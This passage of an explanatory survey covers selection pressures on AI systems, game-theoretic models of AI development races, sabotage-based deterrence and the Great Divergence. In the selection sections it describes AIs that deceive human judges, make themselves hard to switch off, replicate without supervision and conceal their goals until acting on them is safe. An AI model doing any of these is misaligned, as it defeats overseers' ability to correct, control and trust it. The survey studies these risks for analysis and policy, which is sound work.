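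He did not claim that either scenario would happen, and wrote that we have no strong reason to think the future environment will or won't favour the traits he feared. This kind of reasoning can show that an outcome is possible and what conditions it would require, but not how likely those conditions are or how fast selection would work if they held. Here the conditions are fast copying, open competition and valued traits that put their holders at a competitive disadvantage.

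### AIs that spread at others' expense

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, started the argument from present-day companies and armed forces, which hand work to AI because it is cheaper and faster than people. At first somebody checks the results, but after months without a mistake, checking looks like a waste of money. Instructions also become vaguer, until an AI that used to write individual advertisements plans entire campaigns, with access to bank accounts and authority over other systems. Organisations that refuse to delegate this much lose to those that do.

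Competition would also select among AI systems. If one company instructs its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI only to avoid getting caught, the second AI has all the first one's options and more, so it will do better whenever breaking the law brings an advantage. Hendrycks expects similar advantages for AIs that deceive people, gather resources or make themselves hard to switch off. If a company has two AI systems and one of them runs half its daily operations, the company will probably shut down the other one.

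An AI that only appears useful may also spread. Developers train models partly by rewarding answers that human judges believe to be true, so they also reward false answers that the judges believe.

Hendrycks calls the traits that competition favours "selfish". He counts an agent as selfish if its behaviour spreads its own information, often at the expense of others, even if it doesn't intend to. For example, male lions kill cubs fathered by their rivals, which accounts for an estimated quarter of all cub deaths. Genes for this behaviour spread because the males that do it father more cubs of their own.

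Hendrycks defines selfishness too broadly to support his conclusion. He writes that an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly, but by that standard a spreadsheet can be selfish too. Seizing power is different from automating a task, and to predict whether an AI would do it, we would need to know which traits competition favours. For that, Hendrycks relies mostly on invented scenarios and a trend in AI design.

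AI developers have repeatedly accepted less understanding and control of their systems in return for better performance. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect, and it could only play chess. Two decades later, AlphaZero taught itself several games by playing against itself. Large language models then acquired abilities that their developers had neither planned nor predicted. This history is good evidence that competition can erode safety, but much weaker evidence that it produces AIs that work against people, because developers chose these methods for their capability and the opacity was a side effect.

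Hendrycks thinks the outcome is avoidable. He suggests carefully designing AIs' motivations, restricting what they can do and building institutions that reward cooperation. He also accepts that coordination on an unprecedented scale could stop the competition driving the process.

### Breeding, and what happens if the animals escape

Boudry and Friederich reply that natural selection comes in degrees. Biological evolution usually works through small, unplanned changes passed from parents to offspring, whereas AI developers make large changes on purpose, with some idea of their effects. Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks never makes clear whether the mutations in his account are copying errors or deliberate alterations. The more foresight goes into the process, the less reason we have to expect the traits that blind selection produces. If AI development resembles their example of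 dog breeding, even ruthless competition between companies might favour docile systems, as long as customers want docility. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further, arguing that AI will be the opposite of selfish or dominant because developers select it for usefulness.

This argument is incomplete, because breeders can select only for traits they can observe. A dog breeder soon finds out whether a dog bites, but someone who buys an AI system may not find out that it is misleading him. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) similarly presents a theorem that, if a test fails to capture what people want, searching more effectively for high scores will raise the scores sooner without producing the intended behaviour. Letting AIs direct their own adaptation could therefore produce the wrong behaviour faster.

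Boudry and Friederich also set aside instrumental convergence, a separate argument for expecting AI to seek power. Almost any goal is easier to achieve for an AI that stays switched on and has plenty of resources, so a capable AI might seek both without any history of selection. Even if their criticism of Hendrycks were entirely correct, it would leave this argument unanswered.

They agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs could gravely endanger human societies if they "go feral", meaning that they reproduce without human supervision and compete to survive. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), a response to a paper by the evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry and two others, repeats this condition. An AI that earned its own money, rented computers and installed copies of itself on them would probably count as feral. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how long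 people will control which AIs reproduce.

Competition may not favour alignment, meaning behaviour that serves human interests, even among AIs that depend on people. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models AIs that need human resources to reproduce. A line of AIs can live off those resources yet gain no advantage over its rivals by being good for people. Alignment then slows the line's own reproduction, although it may help people to support AI systems in general. Selection might therefore favour AIs that leave alignment to others, even if both populations could benefit from it.

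### How strongly goals are inherited

The economist Tyler Cowen objected that Hendrycks's argument lacked a model. Some models now exist. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) presents one in which each AI designs its successors. People decide how much computing power those successors get but do not control their design. An AI's fitness, $f$, is the computing power it is allocated.

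Harris starts from a classic result in biology, Fisher's fundamental theorem. If offspring are exactly like their parents, average fitness rises in each generation by

$$\Delta\bar f=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{\bar f}$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(f)$ is the variance of fitness in the population. Suppose half the AIs have a fitness of 1 and the other half a fitness of 2. The average is 1.5 and the variance 0.25, so the average in the next generation is about 1.67. Hendrycks cites the same theorem when he argues that variety among AIs would help them adapt.

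The theorem fails if offspring differ enough from their parents, and an AI's successor might have almost nothing in common with it. Harris describes a single line of AIs in which each one designs a slightly worse successor. Fitness can fall to zero because the better designs no longer exist. Selection alone therefore doesn't guarantee fitter AIs, let alone more selfish ones.

To get a guarantee, Harris also assumes that every AI has at least some fixed chance of leaving a "locked" copy, which only produces copies of itself. If fitness also has an upper limit, the population converges on the highest fitness that any line of designs can reach. Whether this is good for people depends on what the fittest AIs are like. Harris shows that if deceiving human judges adds to an AI's fitness on top of its real ability, selection will favour both ability and deception. He suggests allocating computing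 power by performance on well-defined tasks, without relying on human opinion, though this would help only if the tasks captured what people wanted.

These theorems describe what happens eventually, without giving the number of generations or years it would take. The model also leaves out communication between AIs, and its AIs cannot change how they design successors in response to what other AIs or people do.

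For speed, animal breeders have a simple rule:

$$R=h^2S$$

$S$ is the difference between the average of the animals chosen as parents and the average of the whole population, and $h^2$, the heritability, is the fraction of that difference that reaches the next generation. $R$ is how far the population's average moves. Suppose we could score AI systems from 0 to 100 on their readiness to deceive. The average is 50, but the systems that developers use as the basis for the next generation have an average of 60, because deception helped them in the market. $S$ is then 10. With a heritability of 0.8, the next generation averages 58, and with a heritability of 0.1 it averages 51. If selection stayed equally strong and a new generation came every six months, the average would reach 90 in two and a half years (five generations) with the higher heritability and in 20 years (40 generations) with the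 lower.

Nobody knows how strongly AIs' goals are inherited from one version to the next. An exact copy inherits everything, but a model trained from scratch gets its goals from its own training, and developers may remove a trait they disliked in the previous version. Hendrycks points out that developers still reuse data, designs and training methods, and that new AIs can learn by imitating old ones, so some resemblance will remain.

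Low heritability also offers little protection if generations are very short. Hendrycks imagines AIs that modify themselves thousands of times an hour, so 40 generations would take a couple of minutes. But selection can't act on a modification until it has had some effect. An AI that plans advertising campaigns has to run one before anyone can tell whether it is better than its predecessor, which may take weeks. The speed of selection therefore depends on how often results come in, which is probably much less often than an AI can edit its own code. Developers can also make $S$ negative by refusing to build on deceptive systems, if they can recognise them.

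### Whether good values can copy a winning strategy

These arguments assume that an AI's goals affect how well it competes, which may not be true. In 2019, Paul Christiano described what he called the strategy-stealing assumption, that actors with good values can copy any competitive strategy open to actors with other values. The name comes from a proof about games like Hex, where an extra move never hurts. The second player in such a game can't have a guaranteed way to win, because the first player could use the same strategy and win sooner.

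Someone who wants to build hospitals and someone who wants to fill the world with paperclips both need money, energy and allies first. They can acquire these resources in the same way, and their values affect what they do only once they start using them. If this were true in general, competition would do little to change the balance between values, and people who began with 60% of the world's resources could expect to end up with roughly 60% of the influence.

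The assumption doesn't require humans to be good workers. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard does the work, but it serves the parents' values. Likewise, AIs might do all the work in an economy on behalf of people. That would require solving the technical problem of getting AIs to pursue the goals people give them, without using so much money or time that careful developers fall behind.

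Competition can go badly in two ways, which discussions often treat as one. In the first, rivals get into a race that harms all of them, such as an arms race, or a rush to settle space in which everyone burns fuel they would prefer to save. Every side would gain from an agreement to slow down, though it may be hard to reach or enforce, depending on what each stands to gain by cheating.

Good values may also be an inherent disadvantage, in which case an agreement doesn't help. The usual illustration is "locusts", imaginary agents that want to grow and consume as fast as possible and have no further use for what they take. Suppose burning an entire galaxy would get colony ships to the next one 1% sooner. The hospital builder and the paperclip maker would both refuse, because they want to use the galaxy for something. Locusts would burn it, and pointing out the waste wouldn't dissuade them,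 because consumption is all they want.

Locusts are an example chosen to break the assumption, but it can also fail in more ordinary ways. An actor may refuse to lie or steal, take time to think before doing something irreversible, or have to protect human bodies that need food and air. It may spend resources making sure that its successors share its values, while a rival doesn't care what its successors want. Each of these is a handicap only against a rival that lacks it, so one has to show that such rivals would arise and gain power. Success also depends on the setting. In space, for example, if defence takes fewer resources than attack, careful settlers can keep whatever they reach first, and locusts can take only the rest.

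William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued in 2025 that fast growth could reward the least scrupulous actors. Suppose two states start with equal output, and one gives up a tenth of its growth rate for safety or decency. If the careless state grows continuously at 3% a year and the careful one at 2.7%, the careful state's share of their combined output takes about 730 years to fall from half to a tenth. At 300% and 270%, it takes a little over seven. The careless state's output doubles about 32 times in both cases, so the careful state falls behind by the same proportion with each doubling. But seven years may not be enough for it to negotiate a treaty, whereas in seven centuries it could reform, form alliances or copy its rival's inventions many times.

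The standard remedy for an inherent disadvantage is to stop the competition. A government or alliance could forbid anyone to create locust-like agents, or limit how fast agents may reproduce, arm themselves or settle space. It would have to enforce these rules indefinitely and at every level where selection occurs, from AI systems to firms and states, without knowing in advance which new kinds of agent would be dangerous.

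A body with that much power could become a tyranny. It could also be incompetent, or protect itself as guilds and monopolies do, by keeping newcomers out until nobody learns or tries anything new. The fair comparison is between unrestrained competition and the control we would probably get, rather than the best control one can imagine. At the end of his paper, Bostrom similarly conceded that a singleton, though it would reduce some risks, might make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

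How much control is worth accepting depends partly on how bad uncontrolled competition would be, which raises questions nobody can answer yet. Agents that cross galaxies and fight off rivals probably have to be very intelligent. If any mind capable of reflecting on itself is conscious, consciousness would survive even the harshest competition, and Bostrom's society without conscious beings could not come about in the way he described. Pleasure and kindness to the weak seem less likely to survive, since a competitor might succeed without either.

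### When competition produces cooperation

In a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025, Beren Millidge was more optimistic about what competition produces. He pointed out that plankton compete fiercely for the same light and nutrients in much the same water, yet no single species has replaced all the others. Organisms have limited energy, so being good at one thing makes them worse at another. When one species becomes very common, others gain by specialising against it, which reduces its advantage. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, and Millidge compared it to weaker parties forming a coalition against whoever is about to take over.

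He thinks human values came from the same process. Groups whose members cooperate beat individuals who fight alone, so affection and friendship evolved because they held groups together, and anger because it led people to punish cheats. Societies later turned these drives into ideas such as justice and duty. Competing AIs might develop similar values, but only under certain conditions, some of which they could easily break.

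| What cooperative values need | How AI might change it |
|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | One AI could become stronger than all the others combined |
| Gains from trade | AIs that each care about a single thing would have less to trade |
| Cheating that is possible but that others can punish | AIs might read one another's minds, making cheating impossible and rules against it unnecessary |
| Memory and reputation | AIs could remember more and deal with one another for longer, which favours cooperation |
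| Good communication | AIs could exchange their internal states directly, which also favours cooperation |
| Limited computing power | AIs might calculate when to cheat in each case and need no general rule against stealing |

On the first condition, he noted that an AI can be more powerful than any other single actor and still be much less powerful than all of them combined. Coalitions can still restrain such an AI. On the last condition, he suggested that moral rules are shortcuts for creatures who can't work out the consequences of every action, such as a theft. AIs that could work them out might cooperate constantly without having any values that a moral philosopher would recognise.

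AIs may also be able to merge, which people can't. Millidge observed that empires stop growing largely because generals rebel and officials keep the taxes. An AI could send out copies of itself instead, so this limit might disappear, and competition among many AIs could end in one enormous mind. He thought such a mind would probably have broadly appealing values, since it would have to persuade others to join. It would have less need for appealing values if it could threaten those who stayed out.

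Readers of the transcript objected that Millidge had explained why AIs would cooperate with one another, but not why they would include people. This objection seems right, because groups often cooperate to compete better with outsiders, and humans might have little to offer a coalition of superintelligent AIs. One reader compared the result to a world of only corporations. Corporations have reputations and keep agreements, but nobody would miss them for their own sake. The plankton example has the same weakness, because it shows that competition can preserve variety, but not that it preserves anything people value.

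### Goals that stay the same

AIs might be able to determine their successors' values, which human parents can't do for their children. They can check that a copy is identical to the original before running it. Bostrom suggested that an upload about to modify its own mind could appoint a copy of itself as a trusted overseer, with the power to undo changes the original would not have wanted. If methods like these worked, an AI's goals might never drift.

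Selection on values can continue even if AIs preserve their goals, because selection requires differences between competitors but not new mutations. Suppose two AIs have different goals that never change, and one AI's goals make it grow faster. Its share will rise towards 100%, as it would if the goals had evolved. Preserving goals can even make selection more reliable. In Harris's model, locked copies only preserve successful designs, and his proof that the fittest AIs take over depends on these copies.

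Selection on values would stop if all the surviving AIs wanted the same things, or if a single AI had no rivals left. It would also stop if an AI's goals made no difference to its success, and AIs that understood their situation might make this happen. For example, an AI that wants to build hospitals in a thousand years has good reason to copy whatever behaviour succeeds now and delay the hospitals until it is safe to build them. Competition would then select for behaviour but not for underlying goals. AIs with decent goals might be hard to tell apart from ruthless ones for a long time, and might never act on those goals if the competition never ended.

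Physics may also limit how well an AI can keep its goals intact. Millidge pointed out that a mind spread across several light years would need years to complete one thought, so it would have to rely on distant successors it could not supervise. How far one set of values could spread would then depend on how well AIs can align other AIs. Within that distance, the values that last could be mostly those the first goal-preserving AIs happened to have, which would depend on who built these AIs and how carefully.

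## Game theory: when rivals race and when they hold back

Rivals, mostly AI companies and states, may race even if they would all prefer to develop AI slowly, because each has to consider what happens if it slows down and the others don't. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when such races happen and what might prevent them.

### One race, different stakes

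Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 10. Each can race, or it can pace itself and take precautions. If both pace themselves, there is a 5% chance of a catastrophe that destroys the prize. Otherwise they split it evenly, so each can expect 0.95 × 5 = 4.75. If only one races, the chance of catastrophe is 20% and the racer otherwise gets 80% of the prize, so it can expect 6.4 and its rival 1.6. If both race, the chance is 40% and they again split any surviving prize evenly, so each can expect 3. These numbers are invented for illustration.

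Racing is the better choice whatever the other developer does. If the other holds back, a developer can expect 6.4 from racing and 4.75 from holding back. If the other races, the figures are 3 and 1.6. Both therefore race and expect 3 each, although they could have expected 4.75 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

So far, a catastrophe costs the developers only the prize. Let $C$ be whatever else each of them would lose, such as its other businesses or the lives of its people. One developer's payoffs are then:

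| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pace** | 4.75 − 0.05C | 1.6 − 0.2C |
| **Race** | 6.4 − 0.2C | 3 − 0.4C |

If $C$ is below 7, racing is still better for each developer whatever its rival does. Between 7 and 11, each developer does best by doing the opposite of the other, as in the game of chicken. At $C = 9$, for instance, a lone racer expects 4.6 and its rival −0.2, while two racers expect −0.6 each. Each developer then has a reason to convince the other that it will race no matter what, which is dangerous if neither backs down. Above 11, pacing is better whatever the rival does.

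A smaller reward for coming first also weakens the case for racing. If $C$ is zero and a lone racer gets only 60% of the prize, the racer expects 4.8, hardly more than the 4.75 from pacing. If $C$ is just 0.4, pacing is better whatever the rival does.

The outcome also depends on how much danger the second racer adds. If the chance of catastrophe with two racers is 25% instead of 40%, and the split is again 80/20, then for any $C$ between 11 and 43 each developer wants to do whatever the other does. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but are tempted to chase hares. Trust would be enough to prevent a race in a stag hunt, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where a developer that trusts its rival to pace has even more reason to race.

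The game the developers play depends on what they believe about the prize and the danger. If a developer thinks $C$ is 5, it will race even if the true figure is 50. $C$ includes only the developers' own losses. Everybody else's losses from a catastrophe might be a thousand times larger, but this would not change the developers' choices unless they cared about those losses or a law made them pay for them.

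### More teams, more hostility, more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that race to build the first powerful AI and can skimp on safety to go faster. According to the abstract, as reproduced on the web page *AI arms race*, more teams and more enmity between them can make a disaster more likely, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, the abstract adds, the danger also increases when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities.

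The example above can show the effect of enmity. If each developer valued a point for its rival at slightly more than half a point of its own, pacing would be the better choice even with $C$ at zero, because a racer takes most of its gain from its rival.

The more teams there are, the more likely it is that at least one is reckless. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If each developer independently had a 5% chance of deciding to race, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 10% with two developers and over 97% with 72. But most of those programmes were never likely to lead, and a careless team that is far behind adds little danger.

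Information about rivals' progress might increase the danger, because a team that knows a rival is just ahead also knows that dropping one more precaution could win the race. A team that knows nothing about its rivals can't tell whether dropping a precaution would make any difference. But a team that learned it was far ahead could be careful and still win, so the overall effect will depend on how close the race is.

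### When safety rules help

Developers may also copy whatever has worked for others. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models this with evolutionary game theory. In the model, successful strategies spread by imitation, as business practices do in Alchian's account. A careless developer moves $s$ times as fast as a careful one but has a probability $p$ of a setback that wipes out its gains.

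In a short race, where the final prize is worth far more than anything earned along the way, a little algebra gives the main results. Measure payoffs per unit of time, and let 1 be the whole prize won at the careful speed. Two careful developers get 1/2 each. A careless developer beats a careful one and expects $s(1-p)$, while the careful one gets nothing. Two careless developers expect $s(1-p)/2$ each. As a group, developers are therefore better off being careful if

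$$p>1-\frac{1}{s}$$

For carefulness to spread, however, it has to do well against a mixture of opponents. If half of them are careful and half careless, a careful developer averages 1/4 and a careless one $3s(1-p)/4$. Carefulness does better only if

$$p>1-\frac{1}{3s}$$

If carelessness makes development 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds for the risk of a setback are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers become careful without being told to, and regulation changes nothing. Between the thresholds, carelessness spreads even though it makes developers worse off, so regulation would help them. At a risk of 60%, for example, their expected returns are 0.3 each, instead of the 0.5 they would get if they were all careful. Below 33%, they are better off being careless, and a rule that forced them to be careful at a risk of 20% would reduce their expected returns by a sixth.

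In a long race, steady income matters more than the final prize, and a setback puts that income at risk. Careful developers therefore tend to prevail, sometimes even where more risk-taking would increase average payoffs. If carelessness is rarely discovered, a developer that starts out careful and then copies its rival's last move does better than one that is always careful. Adding this retaliatory strategy to a short race doesn't change the thresholds. Conditional strategies don't always promote safety, however. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an evolutionary model in which competition can favour conditional carelessness.

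The finding that regulation can reduce welfare refers only to the developers' average payoff. In the basic model, a setback harms only the developer that caused it. Han and his colleagues get similar results when the racers share the damage, but their model still leaves out harm to people outside the race. If a setback could kill bystanders, a 20% risk would hardly be a reason to leave developers alone. A regulator would also have to know $s$ and $p$, and nobody knows them for superintelligence.

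A later review, *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026), criticises existing models for concentrating on arms races and winner-takes-all contests. Commercial and open-weight models (those whose trained parameters are public) already coexist and serve different customers. Joint safety testing, or an agreement to share extraordinary profits, could also make finishing first less important. In the opening example, this would be like moving from an 80/20 split to a 60/40 one. The review adds that most models leave out users, who might abandon a developer after a scandal and so make carelessness less profitable.

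The review also distinguishes AI from climate change, where the usual problem is that nobody wants to pay for a benefit everyone shares. In AI, many of the worst risks may fall first on developers and their immediate users, which would give developers more reason to be careful, but only if they recognised the danger in time. Attempts to quantify the effects of particular regulations are still rare, according to the review, so these models are more useful for working out when a rule could help than for predicting what a given law would do.

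A voluntary promise to be careful changes the payoffs only if breaking it brings a penalty. In the opening example with $C$ at zero, a penalty above 1.65 would make pacing the better choice whatever the other developer did. If others discovered only half the violations, the penalty would have to exceed 3.3. The penalty could be a fine or the rival's own response.

### Restraint without a regulator

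The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh use two models to study whether that response is enough to keep companies careful. In the first, from *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two firms each advance their technology until they stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Only advancing the frontier is dangerous, so once both firms have stopped, they can safely profit from what they have built.

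If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both will have stopped by the time the danger cancels out the gain from continuing against a rival that stands still. Neither needs a promise from the other. Each knows that if it stops at that point, its rival will see this and have no reason to go on. In one of their examples, the latest stopping time is

$$\tau=\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\frac{\beta+\gamma/2}{\lambda_0}$$

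Here $\beta$ measures how much the prize grows as technology improves, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly a lead affects how the prize is divided. The initial rate of disaster is $\lambda_0$, and $\kappa$ is how fast that rate rises. With $\beta = 0.3$, $\lambda_0 = 0.2$ and $\kappa = 0.4$, raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 1 moves the latest stopping time from 1.0 to 3.5 and raises the highest disaster rate the firms tolerate from 0.3 to 0.8. So competition can make development much more dangerous even when both firms eventually stop and neither can hide anything.

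If firms are too slow to learn that a rival has stopped, stopping first becomes a bad idea. The firm that stops makes no further technological progress, while its rival takes its customers and continues to risk disaster. Racing until disaster strikes can then be an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm would gain by changing its behaviour alone. Faster detection removes this equilibrium, but it also gives each firm a reason to wait for the other to stop first.

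Trust also matters, because a firm may suspect that its rival would never stop. If the suspicion is strong, both firms race until disaster. If it is moderate, they might either stop at once or race to the end. Somewhat faster detection can then make matters worse, because a firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop. Immediate stopping becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough.

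This partly contradicts *Racing to the Precipice*, which finds that information is dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh point out that each team in that model chooses once and can't respond to what it sees. A team may start sprinting when it learns how capable a rival is, but it may also stop when it learns that the rival has stopped.

In the second model, by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can slow down, pause and start again. Safety knowledge meanwhile improves at a steady rate $g$, expressed as a fraction of the fastest possible rate of AI development. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge. Let $\alpha$ be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, $\beta$ the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and $\lambda$ the effective rate of disaster in a race. The two thresholds are

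$$(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)\quad\text{and}\quad(1-g)\alpha$$

If $\lambda$ is below the lower threshold, the firms can't sustain a safe pace. Between the thresholds, both racing and pacing are equilibria, so the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. Above the upper threshold, pacing remains an equilibrium, but constant racing does not. With $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and $g = 0.5$, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. If safety knowledge improves at 0.9 of top speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes restraint easier because firms that wait for it give up less growth.

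In the middle range, both firms prefer pacing but may race anyway. In one example, if the leader slowed down while its rival kept racing, then resumed racing once the rival caught up, it would end up only about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced throughout. Even that small loss is enough to deter it from slowing down.

Secrecy makes the middle range harder to manage. If firms see each other's models only after release, a firm that breaks an understanding can build a lead before its rival responds. With the numbers above and a constant $\lambda$ of 0.9, the paper's formula implies that pacing can last if this delay is no more than about 0.61 time units. At a $\lambda$ of 0.6, the limit falls to about 0.09. An understanding is therefore most fragile when the danger is just large enough to justify one.

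Both models assume two firms that know the size of the danger and care only about profits. Firms that also cared about human lives would find it easier to hold back. But real companies disagree about the danger, and if one believes $\lambda$ is 0.2 and the other believes it is 2, they won't agree on which case they are in.

AI executives' statements don't show whether they are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that. Their statements are consistent with a stag hunt, but someone in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome a pause by everybody and would have good reason to hide any plan to cheat.

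### The case against racing

It might be a mistake for a state to race even if it expects to win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, make this case against the view that a country, usually the US, should try to build AGI before its rivals. They begin by granting what supporters of racing tend to believe: that AGI is feasible soon, that sole control of it would bring a decisive strategic advantage, that a rival with this advantage would be a grave threat, and that others are racing or soon will be. They then revise the payoffs in steps:

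| | Neither races | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting how much the winner gains | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first revision reflects dangers that would remain even if AI were perfectly obedient. The winner might misuse it, or the loser might start a war to prevent defeat. AI might also help find an enemy's nuclear missiles and submarines, which would weaken the threat of retaliation that now deters a first strike. Laws and treaties to address these dangers take time, and so does safety research. If a race doubles the speed of AI development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one. Tests that reveal a dangerous model also help little if competition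 keeps the developer from stopping.

Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced models to study and that such models could eventually do safety research themselves. This argument may hold for technical problems, but a more capable model doesn't by itself produce an agreement between the US and China.

The second revision concerns the prize, since a small lead may not bring domination. Rivals can shrink a large lead by copying or stealing the model, or by attacking data centres. If progress becomes explosive, the leader might also lose control of its AI, and then no country would win.

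Only the third revision makes holding back the better response to a rival that holds back. Lowering the payoff when both race from 2 to 1 still leaves a prisoner's dilemma. After the second revision, racing is still better if the rival races and at least as good if the rival holds back. The third revision raises the payoff for mutual restraint to 5, which assumes that countries can benefit substantially from cooperating. The result is a stag hunt, in which holding back is the better choice if the chance that the rival will do the same is above one in three. That threshold depends on the exact numbers, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the numbers should be taken seriously.

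They may even have overstated the benefits of racing, because when they count the risks, they don't reduce the payoff for racing alone, even though a lone racer could also lose control of its AI.

They don't say whether a state should race if its rival is certain to, which is the case that most worries supporters of racing. They argue instead that no rival is certain to race and that starting a race makes the other side more likely to join. In 2025 they saw no AGI race under way, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many frontier models were open-weight.

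An agreement not to race would need a way to verify compliance. Training frontier models has so far required large computing centres, which are relatively easy to monitor, but more efficient methods could make smaller sites sufficient. Inspections might also reveal trade or military secrets. Punishing violations could be harder still, because a fine would do little to deter a state that expects to dominate the world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention severe economic sanctions but concede that there are few concrete proposals.

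*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, is far more pessimistic about cooperation. It argues that AI will be harder to restrain than nuclear weapons, because military and civilian AI are difficult to separate, compliance is harder to verify and entry is cheaper. It cites the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years despite international talks about such weapons. But countries already at war have much less reason to hold back than countries at peace. The paper also assumes that each actor does better by racing whatever the others do, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum deny.

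### Deterrence by sabotage

If states can't agree to hold back, they might still deter each other from racing. Hendrycks proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), written with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise the proposal, a state that saw a rival trying to build superintelligence would disable the project by covert sabotage, open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, strikes on data centres. If every state expected this, none would have much reason to try. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this mutually assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutually assured destruction in nuclear strategy.

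In the opening example with $C$ at zero, suppose that successful sabotage leaves a lone racer with nothing. Racing alone is then worse than pacing if sabotage has more than a 26% chance of success, so the threat doesn't have to be very reliable, but it does have to be believable. If sabotage restores the even split, the other developer gains at most 3.15 from it (4.75 instead of 1.6). A state that expected to lose more than that from retaliation would probably not attack, and its rival might count on this.

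A state also has to find the project before sabotaging it. Suppose that 2 of 100 large data centres are secretly being used to build superintelligence, and that intelligence agencies identify 90% of such projects but wrongly suspect 5% of the other centres. They would suspect about seven centres, about five of them wrongly. A cyberattack on one of those five might be forgiven, but a missile strike could start a war.

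Better defences could make such strikes more likely. If AI companies learn to keep out hackers and saboteurs, perhaps with the help of their own AI systems, missiles may be the only option left for states that want to stop the companies. Progress also comes from better algorithms and from computing spread over many sites, neither of which offers an obvious target. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore expect deterrence to delay superintelligence but not to prevent it permanently.

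Deterrence also works only if governments agree about what is at stake. A government that thinks superintelligence is hype may not believe that anyone would bomb a data centre over it, and so may continue development until an attack happens. States might also train their AI systems to outmanoeuvre their enemies, which could make the systems more inclined to seek power and harder to control.

A race could itself lead to nuclear war, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure whether deterrence would make war more or less likely. They think deterrence might give states time to work out safety measures and agree on inspections. But states that have been sabotaging each other's data centres may be reluctant to let foreign inspectors in.

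## History: what earlier transitions did to those who fell behind

The Industrial Revolution is the best-documented case of countries falling behind in a technological transition. Income gaps between countries widened afterward, in what historians call the Great Divergence. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* examines whether AI might bring a second one.

### How far incomes diverged

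In 1800, income per head in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's, according to ChatGDP, a blog on economic growth. Today it is about a twenty-fifth. Britain had to grow only about 0.7 percentage points a year faster than Mali to open that gap, a difference that is hardly noticeable from one year to the next. British incomes have risen more than tenfold since 1800, so Malian incomes must have at least doubled even as the country fell behind.

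Larger groups of countries moved apart at about the same speed. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) compares seventeen rich countries, which it calls Western, with the rest of the world. Average income in the Western group was 1.9 times the average elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. Incomes outside the Western group rose almost fivefold over that period, while Western incomes rose about 18.5-fold.

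Some countries became poorer in absolute terms as well as relative to others. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that China's share of world output fell from about a third in 1820 to a twentieth in 1950, and that its income per head fell by about a quarter. Its relative decline left it less able to prevent absolute losses, because industrial countries could build better warships and guns. China lost wars to Britain, France and Japan, and also fought several ruinous wars at home.

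An early lead didn't guarantee staying ahead, either. Britain, Davidson's example of a country that outgrew the others, had a smaller economy than the US by the 1870s.

### Late arrival and light use

A country can fall behind because it gets a new technology late or because it makes little use of the technology once it arrives. Comin and Mestieri separate these causes with data on 25 technologies, from spinning machinery to the internet, in 139 countries. They trace how the use of each technology grew in each country, after allowing for the size of the economy. The curves tend to have the same shape, but they lie further to the right where the technology arrived later and level off lower where it is used less intensively. They discarded about a third of their estimates as imprecise or implausible, which left 1,189 country-technology pairs.

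New technologies now reach countries much sooner after they are invented. Spinning machinery took an average of 130 years from its invention to reach the countries in the data, telephones took 49, personal computers 14 and the internet 6. The delay between rich and poor countries has shrunk too. Trends fitted to the data imply that a technology invented in 1820 reached non-Western countries about 42 years later than Western ones, and a technology invented in 1983 only three or four years later.

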